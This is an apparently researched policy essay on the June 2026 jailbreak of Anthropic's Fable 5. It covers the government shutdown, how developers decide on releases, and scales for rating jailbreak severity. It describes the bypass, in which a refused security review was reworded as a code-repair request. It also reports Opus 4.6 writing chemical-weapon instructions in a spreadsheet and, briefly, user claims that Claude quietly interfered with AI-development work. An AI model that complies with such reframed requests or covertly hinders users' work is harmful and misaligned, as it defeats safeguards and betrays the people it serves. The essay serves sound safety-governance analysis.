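This is right about the standard as Anthropic described it, since testers find narrow jailbreaks in every leading model. But according to the official who spoke to Axios, the administration's standard applied only to models at Mythos's level or above, which would have to go through the government before release. In June, only Anthropic's models were at that level. The rule would therefore have reached other developers as they caught up, rather than stopping the whole industry at once. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol that summer even though the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in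 every round of testing, so the government evidently did not treat every known jailbreak as a reason to keep a model off the market.

Moussouris objected that there had been no real bypass. She thinks Fable 5 complied because the researchers' request was defensive. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing software. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed in a blog post also titled *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, and pointed out that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

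Their argument gives reasons the request should be legal and useful, but it doesn't show that the guardrail worked. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to refuse security reviews of this kind, and the model did the same work when it was called something else, so the guardrail was bypassed. In Anthropic's terms this was a minor jailbreak, because it reached only into the safety margin. Moussouris's point is better understood as a reason to think the bypass did little damage.

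She and other security experts asked the Commerce Secretary in an open letter to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported dozens of signatories on Monday 15 June, and Techzine's *'Fix this code'* later reported more than a hundred. They wrote that other models could reproduce the reported findings, and that the order had left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers defenders similar abilities. They also doubted that Mythos-class models were unique, saying that AI had been finding bugs and writing exploits at a superhuman level since the previous year.

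The letter is good evidence of how the profession saw the order, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak. Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read the paper when they signed. She had read it, but at Anthropic's invitation. The claim that Mythos-class models are nothing special is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's tests, in which Mythos 5 built Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. The critics' case would be stronger if it dropped this claim and focused on what the bypass had unlocked.

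Several critics accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict a model, but objected to how it had done so. Jimmy Goodrich, who studies technology and security at the University of California, told Reuters that the order was poorly thought out because it even banned Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. Senator Mark Warner wanted clear rules and consistent standards, and asked whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had played a part. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

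### Whether the jailbreak was the real reason

Warner's suspicion had some basis. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order.

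A dispute over access to Mythos may have mattered more. According to a Washington Post report summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. But trust had suffered, and the Post reports that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

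The form of the order fits this explanation. The order took Mythos 5 away from its users, but they already had the model without Fable 5's filter, so a bypass of that filter was no reason to cut them off. The order also banned foreigners, which doesn't address a jailbreak, since an American criminal can use one too. Both features make more sense if officials were also worried about who had access to Mythos. The jailbreak set off the order, but may not have been enough to cause it alone.

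### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, but Herrera and Nolan note that many AI security experts say there is no known way to build them. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

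The unfiltered model therefore returned before the filtered one, though to far fewer people. That order is reasonable if the government trusts the users. It also let some defenders resume their work while Anthropic and the government were still deciding what to do about Fable 5.

Anthropic's technical concession was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the order came and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

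The classifier produced more false positives in everyday coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted. She was wrong that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, if blocking this particular technique counts as a fix. But other models would do the same work without a jailbreak, so honest users put up with the false positives for a modest gain in security. The gain would be larger if the classifier also stopped people from using repair requests to find very difficult flaws, but the 99% figure covers only the technique in the report.

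Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that are significantly more capable in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the testers.
- It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards so that others can test them.
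- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

These may matter more than the classifier, because they apply to future models and to jailbreaks not yet found. They are not entirely new, since Anthropic says it had already worked with the government to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. That work had evidently not produced an agreement on how bad a jailbreak would have to be before someone withdrew the model. Anthropic and several partners began drafting a severity scale for this purpose, and Anthropic created a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

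In June, Anthropic said that testers had found no universal jailbreak. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the successor it released in September, Anthropic instead reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The two statements aren't equivalent, because a jailbreak could be fairly broad and still fall below critical severity.

### What the shutdown achieved

Withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's own computers is quick and complete. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 less than five hours after the order. The shutdown guaranteed that nobody could keep using the jailbreak on the model, which no filter can do.

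But the withdrawal did not remove the reported ability, even from Anthropic's own service. The order left Opus 4.8 online, and according to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. In the earlier formula, M and S were about equal for everything the report is known to have shown, so taking Fable 5 offline prevented almost no harm of that kind. It could have prevented serious harm only if the technique also gave access to Mythos 5 abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. That was a reasonable worry on the evening of 12 June. Testers could have investigated it by trying the technique on harder code, and if it had failed there, there would have been no good case for keeping the model offline.

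The model stayed offline until 1 July, more than five times as long as it had been available. It isn't public how much of that time Anthropic needed to train and test the classifier and how much went into negotiation. A developer can also train a classifier while the model is running, perhaps with a cruder filter in place, as long as the jailbreak isn't doing serious damage.

The shutdown's downsides are easier to identify. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Nolan reports British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. French politicians took the shutdown as proof that their country should not depend on technology a foreign government can switch off. Defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although nobody had reported a problem with their use of it.

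The order could also discourage developers from being open with the government about their models, according to Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Pliny cited fear of further bans as one reason for keeping his next jailbreak to himself. Anthropic itself had published the most worrying result about Fable 5's guardrails, the UK institute's jailbreak, in its system card on launch day. A developer that expects a ban may be less willing to publish such a result.

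In the government's favour, the order got Anthropic's full attention. Within 18 days the company had built a targeted fix and promised the government more access than before. Anthropic says it moved quickly on the bypass even though it thought the finding minor, but it is hard to believe it would have offered all of this as fast with its best model still on sale. The threat of withdrawal can therefore be useful even when withdrawal prevents little harm. The threat would probably lose its force if officials carried it out over every minor bypass, because developers would then gain little by keeping jailbreaks of their models minor.

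In late June, two weeks after the government imposed the harshest remedy available, CNAS still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested. The case is therefore poor evidence against ever withdrawing a model. If Amazon had found a technique that reliably got Fable 5 to carry out a complete attack on a company's network, a shutdown of a few days would have been easy to defend, because no other public model could have done this as well.

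## How do developers decide whether a known jailbreak should hold back a release?

In June 2026, US officials decided what Anthropic had to do about a jailbreak. Usually the developer decides before launch, under rules it wrote itself. These rules specify in detail which dangerous abilities call for safeguards but are vague about how well the safeguards have to work.

### What the written policies require

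Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned. It covers four kinds of dangerous ability:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to design new ones
- carrying out sabotage from a position of trust, for instance inside an AI company
- automating the work of top research teams

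For each ability, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every developer should do.

For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep vetted access, red-teaming, bug bounties and classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It recommends that every developer make a strong case that its measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". The standard is higher for new weapons, where even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

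Under this wording, a known jailbreak needn't count against the model if it works only occasionally or the developer fixes it within days. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours, attempts or prohibited answers would stop a release. Its promise about its own classifiers is easier to check, but attackers beat the first Constitutional Classifiers, so the minimum it promises is a system with known weaknesses.

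The policy has no separate threshold for hacking, the ability at the centre of the June order, because none of the four abilities is hacking as such. Anthropic says the policy covers only the most severe potential harms and that other documents, such as its usage rules, deal with other risks.

Four other developers published comparable policies in 2025:

- **OpenAI**, in its *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with "High" capability.
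- **Google DeepMind**, in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, requires an internal governance body to find the argument for safety adequate before the general release of a model that has reached a "critical capability level".
- **Meta**, in its *Frontier AI Framework*, holds back a model that poses "high" risk until countermeasures bring the risk down to "moderate".
- **xAI**, in its *Risk Management Framework*, requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests.

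Only xAI sets a numerical limit, and whether a model meets it depends on how testers word the requests. A model can refuse 19 out of 20 plainly worded harmful requests and still answer most of them once an attacker adds a jailbreak. FAR.AI found dozens of universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 by random search. xAI's limit could have blocked that model's release only if it was still in force in 2026 and xAI applied it to jailbroken requests.

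### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required safeguards to be in place before Anthropic deployed a model that had passed a danger threshold. A follow-up assessment also had to confirm that the model needed no further safeguards. However, if Anthropic found that a model needed safeguards it couldn't provide immediately, it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until they were ready.

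In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

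Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The new policy requires the company to explain its decision in a Risk Report, whereas the old one set in advance what would happen if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. Each describes the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic doesn't publish one for every release, but it promises a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model.

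In October 2024, Anthropic described how it intended to respond to jailbreaks discovered after release, in non-binding plans that are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It would patch the weakness and retrain its classifiers. If it couldn't patch immediately, it would change the model's instructions to reinforce the safety rules, and it would refer difficult cases to human reviewers. The plans didn't include withdrawing the model, so the company's objection to the June order was consistent with them.

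### From a red team's hours to expected harm

Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn a red-team result into a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is about a hypothetical developer, and in outline it works like this:

1. The developer estimates how much harm people would do with an unguarded version of the model, and how much they would do without the model.
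2. A red team tries to get the model's help with realistic misuse, under the conditions a real attacker would face. If monitoring leads to a ban, the team needs a new account. If the developer patches a jailbreak, the team needs another one. The developer records how much effort all this takes.
3. The developer estimates how many people would attempt this misuse in a year, and how many of them would put in that much effort.
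4. It combines these figures with the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success does. The result is the expected harm per year.
5. If the expected harm is low enough, the developer releases the model. It then keeps updating the estimate as new jailbreaks appear.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that 1,000 unskilled people a year try to break into a company's network and extort money. Without the model 1% of them succeed, with its full help 5% do, and each success causes $2 million of damage. An unguarded model would raise the number of successes from 10 to 50 and add $80 million of damage a year. With a guardrail, the added damage is

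attackers × share who get through × increase in success rate × damage per success.

Suppose the red team needs 20 hours to get the model's full help, and 10% of attackers would persist for that long. Bans add another 20 hours, and only 4% would persist for the full 40 hours. Suppose also that someone may publish a universal jailbreak, which every attacker can then use until the developer blocks it.

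| Situation (all numbers invented) | Share of attackers who get through | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 100% | $80 million |
| Guardrail that takes 20 hours to break | 10% | $8 million |
| The same guardrail, with bans | 4% | $3.2 million |
| With bans, and one public jailbreak that works for 10 days | 6.6% | $5.3 million |
| With bans, and one public jailbreak that works for 90 days | 27.7% | $22.1 million |

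If the developer will accept at most $10 million of added damage a year, it can release the model even though its red team has broken the guardrail, but it shouldn't if it expects to need 90 days to repair a public jailbreak. In this example, a slow repair does more damage than the bans prevent, so a developer needs evidence of how fast it can repair jailbreaks, as well as how long its guardrail lasts, to justify a release.

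The developer can also start with the limit and calculate what share of attackers can get through. With a limit of $10 million, the release fails if more than 12.5% do. The developer could estimate how many hours of effort would deter the other 87.5%, and publish that number before the red team starts work. This would specify a jailbreak result that stops a release, which Anthropic's policy doesn't do.

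### Which numbers are guesses

The red team directly measures only one input to the release decision, its own effort. That measurement depends on who the testers are and what access they have. If they find no jailbreak, the developer learns only that finding one takes longer than the time they had.

The developer has to estimate the number of attackers, their persistence, their chances of success and the damage they would do. A change in one of these estimates can reverse the decision. If 20% of attackers, rather than 4%, would persist for 40 hours, the added damage rises from $3.2 million to $16 million, and the model fails the test even though the guardrail is the same.

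So far, experiments can narrow some of the estimates only slightly. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, was consistent with both no effect and a gain of about 6 percentage points. In the hacking example, a 6-point gain would mean that an unguarded model added $120 million of damage a year. Developers' own records contain better evidence about persistence, but outsiders can't check it.

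Averages also work badly for very rare, very large harms. If one successful biological attack could kill millions of people, the average depends almost entirely on a tiny probability that nobody can measure. A developer might reasonably set a limit on how easily its safeguards can fail, without claiming to know the expected number of deaths.

A developer that wants to release a model and a critic who opposes the release can probably each find plausible numbers to support their position. But the method requires the developer to write down its assumptions. A critic can then dispute the 4%, which is easier than disputing a statement that the safeguards are sufficient.

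### Why one kind of test is not enough

Developers need two kinds of test for this calculation. They test the model with its safeguards off to measure what an attacker would gain from a successful jailbreak, and they attack it with the safeguards on to measure how hard it is to jailbreak.

FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish both, and illustrates why with four models from 2024. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. Then they rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and recorded how often the models complied.

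| Model | Correct answers to the chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o complied far more often than o1, but a test of knowledge alone would have rated them equally dangerous. Testing only compliance would have put o1 in the same group as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a jailbreak of o1 would have been more serious because o1 scored much higher on knowledge.

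The models tested are long out of date, and FAR.AI calls its cut-offs for acceptable results arbitrary. Measuring whether a model complies with a dangerous request is easier than measuring whether it can resist an expert who keeps trying, so a developer would also need to test models under sustained attack.

The numbers are more out of date than the argument. A company may be able to release a weak model safely with poor guardrails, because jailbreaking it gives an attacker little help. But if the company never tests those guardrails, it won't find out that they are inadequate for its next, more capable model.

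When FAR.AI made this comparison, OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic had reported what low-refusal versions of its models could do, but not how well its safeguards worked, and Google had tested only the guarded version of Gemini 1.5. Reporting has since improved at Anthropic and OpenAI. For example, OpenAI published the jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking scores with blocking both on and off.

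### Releases with known weaknesses

In April 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak within six hours in the version it tested. The release decision should depend on how well the safeguards work at launch, after any repairs, which requires a second test. A repair can stop the reported technique without making the next one much harder to find. The institute expected this of OpenAI's later repairs to GPT-5.6 Sol.

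OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra in September. After delaying parts of the model's development and release, it limited the most advanced security functions to a small group of testers. This reduces the number of people who can use those functions without a jailbreak. But if the public and restricted versions share the same underlying model, as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos do, the public version still has the ability, and the limit depends on how well the guardrails hold.

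In July 2026, Grok 4.5 was on the market with safeguards that FAR.AI could break for $58. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI calls weak security "a choice, not a limit of technology", because other developers already use the missing defences. xAI may have judged that its model couldn't do enough damage to need those defences. That would be a legitimate argument if tests without the safeguards supported it.

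Anthropic itself found and disclosed a weakness in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes pilot tests in which the model operated ordinary programs on a screen. The model wrote detailed instructions for a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet and kept accounts for a criminal gang, both of which it rarely or never did in text conversations. Anthropic concluded that its standard training probably works less well when a model is using software.

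The previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results in the same tests, so holding back Opus 4.6 would not have removed the weakness from the market. It would have prevented only whatever extra harm the more capable model could do. But this reasoning could excuse any weakness that a company had overlooked in an earlier model. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the model was still available on 7 November 2026 and that Anthropic won't retire it before 5 February 2027. The weakness may no longer be there, since Anthropic can add filters to a model without replacing it.

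In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's safety documents, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model with its existing level of protection, but he thought the company's procedure for deciding this had broken down. The formal tests were no longer very informative, so Anthropic relied on overall judgment. For one threshold, on automated AI research, it went ahead after surveying its own employees. Mowshowitz added that every other company's system was worse.

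### What changed after Fable 5

Anthropic released its next public Mythos-class model, Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. The model was better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin, although it says the classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic also kept Fable 5's biological safeguards because it judged, with some uncertainty, that the new model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons.

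But Anthropic relaxed one important restriction. Anyone could now ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Less than three months earlier, Amazon's researchers had needed to disguise this request as a repair job.

The June jailbreak looks less serious in hindsight because Anthropic evidently came to regard this kind of help as safe enough for the general public. Officials may still have been right to worry about what else the technique might unlock. A developer can make a jailbreak disappear by permitting what it used to prohibit, so comparing the number of known jailbreaks in two models is misleading unless both have the same prohibitions.

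Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, with blocks down about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

Both claims can be true if the new classifiers are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But a developer could also reduce the number of blocks by narrowing the safety margin. To find out which happened, someone would have to attack both versions with the same methods and effort. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. Such tests are valuable, but they don't by themselves establish how well Fable's filters withstand an attacker.

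The potential harm was greater than with Fable 5.1. With its more permissive safeguards, the underlying model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. If two models have equally robust safeguards, the more capable one poses more risk.

Anthropic also delayed a model that autumn, but not because of a jailbreak. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would use the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from training to safety and security work, which includes safeguards.

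In these cases, the developers slowed down because a model was becoming too capable for their protections. None appears to have held a model back solely because of a single jailbreak. That is reasonable if they can fix individual jailbreaks quickly. It is harder to defend when a tester keeps finding new ones within hours, because attackers then need roughly as much effort after each fix as before.

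### How competition affects the calculation

A company's competitors affect how dangerous its own model looks. In the invented example, the model raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5%. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can jailbreak for a few dollars. Attackers then have a 5% chance with or without the first company's model, so that company can say its model adds no risk, even without guardrails. The rival can say the same. By this method, neither company is responsible for any of the $80 million of damage a year that they add together.

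Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the comparison with competitors, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must also get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic must also explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

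OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such clauses are understandable, since a company that holds back a release when its rivals don't gives up customers and may prevent little harm. But they let the least careful developer weaken everyone else's standards. FAR.AI likewise argues that public safety depends heavily on whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, because attackers can switch to it.

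Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did far better in FAR.AI's tests than those of their competitors xAI and Google, so competition doesn't make weak guardrails inevitable. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. But customers dislike having harmless requests blocked, so a company can gain business by blocking less. Building better classifiers would be a useful response to this pressure, but it would be dangerous to narrow the safety margin instead.

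Anthropic's commercial incentives became stronger in November 2026, when it went public. Amodei said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", but Wright reports that some employees doubt whether it can reconcile its commitment to safety with its duty to shareholders. Its six-week delay of a model is evidence that it will still accept some commercial cost, though the company chose the delay's timing and length itself.

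A developer may also benefit from its own restrictions. In late November some users accused Claude of quietly interfering with their work on AI development, which would hinder potential competitors. Anthropic restricts a narrow set of such tasks in Opus 5.5 to slow the arrival of AI that can improve itself, and promises to notify users whenever another model takes over. It is unclear whether the behaviour the users described is related to these restrictions. The users cannot check, and neither can people who want to know whether a restriction exists for safety or for profit.

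### Who checks the developer's judgment

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible officer normally make the final decision on whether safeguards are adequate. They answer to the board and the Trust. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Reports, so it would be hard to hide a serious problem from everyone at the company.

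The policy gives outsiders less power. Anthropic has to commission a full external review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree and the report leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk themselves. The Trust can also request a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release, and they may finish after the board has seen the report. A separate yearly review examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it made good decisions.

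Developers need to be involved because they know their systems best and hold most of the evidence. But they also choose which tests to run, what counts as a serious jailbreak and how much risk is acceptable. A company under pressure to launch can adjust any of these choices without misreporting its results.

An outside standard would make such adjustments easier to notice. FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard, listing known attacks that every leading model should withstand. The list includes only attacks that some developers already defend against, so a company can't claim that the standard is impossible to meet. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. A developer whose model failed would have to explain why it had released the model without defences that its competitors already use, though passing wouldn't prove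 that a model was secure.

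## How can the severity of a jailbreak be rated, and who should act on it?

In June 2026, officials had to decide how serious one successful attack was. FAR.AI's standard wouldn't have helped them, because it helps buyers find out whether a model withstands known attacks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for judging individual jailbreaks. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then.

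### Four scores from 0 to 3

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The rater scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four dimensions.

| Dimension | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | The model can do about as much in a cyberattack as one without safeguards |
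| Capability scope | It works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it | It works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

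Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The rater adds severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical.

Simply adding the scores would produce strange rankings. Suppose a trick that anyone can find online gets a model to do many things that free tools already do. It would score 0 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other criteria, for a total of 9. A secret technique that gives a few experts the full power of an unguarded model against one kind of target might score 3 for capability gain and 0 on the other criteria, for a total of 3, although it is far more dangerous.

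The Forum therefore treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The ceiling stops a jailbreak that adds no capability from getting a high rating just because it is popular, and the floor presumably stops a powerful one from getting a low rating just because it is hard to find or use. This fits the earlier formula for the harm a guardrail prevents, q × (M − S). Capability gain roughly corresponds to M − S, and if that is zero, the guardrail prevents no harm whatever the value of q.

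Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell such attacks, and models with fewer safeguards may help with them, so a jailbreak that only gets a model to launch an ordinary denial-of-service attack scores 0. The jailbreak scores higher if the attack is better than any the attacker could have bought. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful. The developer should still deal with it under its usage policies and the ordinary security ratings.

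### Anthropic's earlier draft

Anthropic published a similar scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), when it brought Fable 5 back in July. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic modelled it on CVSS and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members of the Forum. Tom's Hardware calls CJS and the Forum's framework "strikingly similar", though it has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the latter. The Forum's framework probably developed from the CJS draft.

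The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. It rates jailbreaks on four axes: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Anthropic distinguishes between skill at hacking, which matters for capability gain, and skill at using language models, which matters for ease of weaponisation. A jailbreak may be hard to operate but produce work that only top hackers could match, or be easy to operate but help only beginner hackers.

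Unreliable output lowers the capability gain from a jailbreak. If a jailbroken model reports 100 flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the three, and the model was supposed to replace that expert.

If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the rater adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level, which the rater may later raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

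- The jailbreak has revealed something very dangerous, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no way to fix the weakness soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with others that the developer hasn't fixed.

The rule against lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to downplay an embarrassing result. But the total can overstate the danger of a jailbreak with a very small capability gain, because the draft counts the other scores unless the gain is zero. The Forum's ceiling seems to handle such cases better.

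Discoverability also depends on what people do after they find a jailbreak. In Anthropic's draft, a technique gets the full score if it is public and 0 if a trusted finder keeps it confidential. A jailbreak's severity rating therefore rises when somebody posts it. This makes sense, since more people can then use it, but a company can also keep its ratings low by requiring its testers to keep jailbreaks secret.

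### What other scales count

In late June, CNAS had proposed four axes of its own for the US government to use: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. They overlap with the industry scales but don't match them exactly.

| What the rater judges | Forum | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks the jailbreak works on | Capability scope | Breadth | Universality |
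| How much work it takes to use | Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponisation | Partly diffusion |
| How easily people can get hold of it | Ease of discovery | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it lasts through a long task | No separate score | No separate score | Depth |

Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or an agent's long task. This is useful for rating cases like the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5, which worked for single exchanges but was unreliable over several steps. A rater using the Forum's scale could account for that unreliability by lowering the score for capability gain or ease of deployment, but two raters might well do this differently.

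CNAS's axes also apply beyond hacking. CNAS considers a jailbreak most universal if it works across several fields. But it doesn't attach numbers to its axes, so they are more like a checklist for an investigation than a scale.

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, scores jailbreaks out of 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 25% of the score on the share of companies affected, 15% on the share of models affected, 30% on the share of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and 30% on the fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and has 80% fidelity. It earns 1.5 points for companies, 1.05 for models, 2 for subjects and 2.4 for fidelity, a total of 6.95.

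This formula leaves out uplift, so a jailbreak that extracts only textbook material could score a perfect 10 if it worked everywhere. But the share of companies affected, which none of the Forum's four dimensions measures, is useful because it shows how many developers have to make repairs.

### The same output in 2021 and today

In both industry scales, the rater measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component that let attackers run their own code on a huge number of servers. The flaw became public in December 2021.

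Suppose a jailbroken model had discovered Log4Shell that month. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then, so the capability gain would have been large. If the technique worked only on this one flaw, it would have scored 0 for breadth, but a rater could have raised the final level because the flaw was so dangerous. Now suppose a model jailbroken today finds the same flaw. The model has done the same thing, but every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated only informational.

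The rating falls because it measures the jailbreak, not the flaw. Log4Shell still has a CVSS base score of 10, the maximum, and a server left unpatched since 2021 is as vulnerable as it was then. Blocking the jailbreak wouldn't protect that server, because an attacker could find the flaw with a scanner instead. A jailbreak rating therefore needs a date, and somebody has to redo it when tools improve.

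### Scoring Amazon's finding

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find flaws by asking it to repair code rather than review it. The scores below are the author's own view of how the finding might score on the Forum's scale, based on public accounts of the experiment.

| Dimension | Author's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | In Anthropic's tests, other public models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration without a jailbreak |
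| Capability scope | 1 | The technique worked on several flaws, but always as part of one kind of task |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | The rewording was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps to get test scripts, which were far from a complete attack |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | Asking for a repair takes no special access or computing, but the technique wasn't public in June (it would score 3 now) |

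Because of the ceiling, the last three scores hardly matter, and the finding belongs at the bottom of the scale, which would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's draft. The rating would be the same if a rater gave it 2 for scope or deployment.

The capability gain is the score that Anthropic and the government would have argued about. It should be 0 based on what the researchers are known to have obtained. It might be 2 or 3 if the technique also worked on very difficult flaws, but no published test has shown whether it does.

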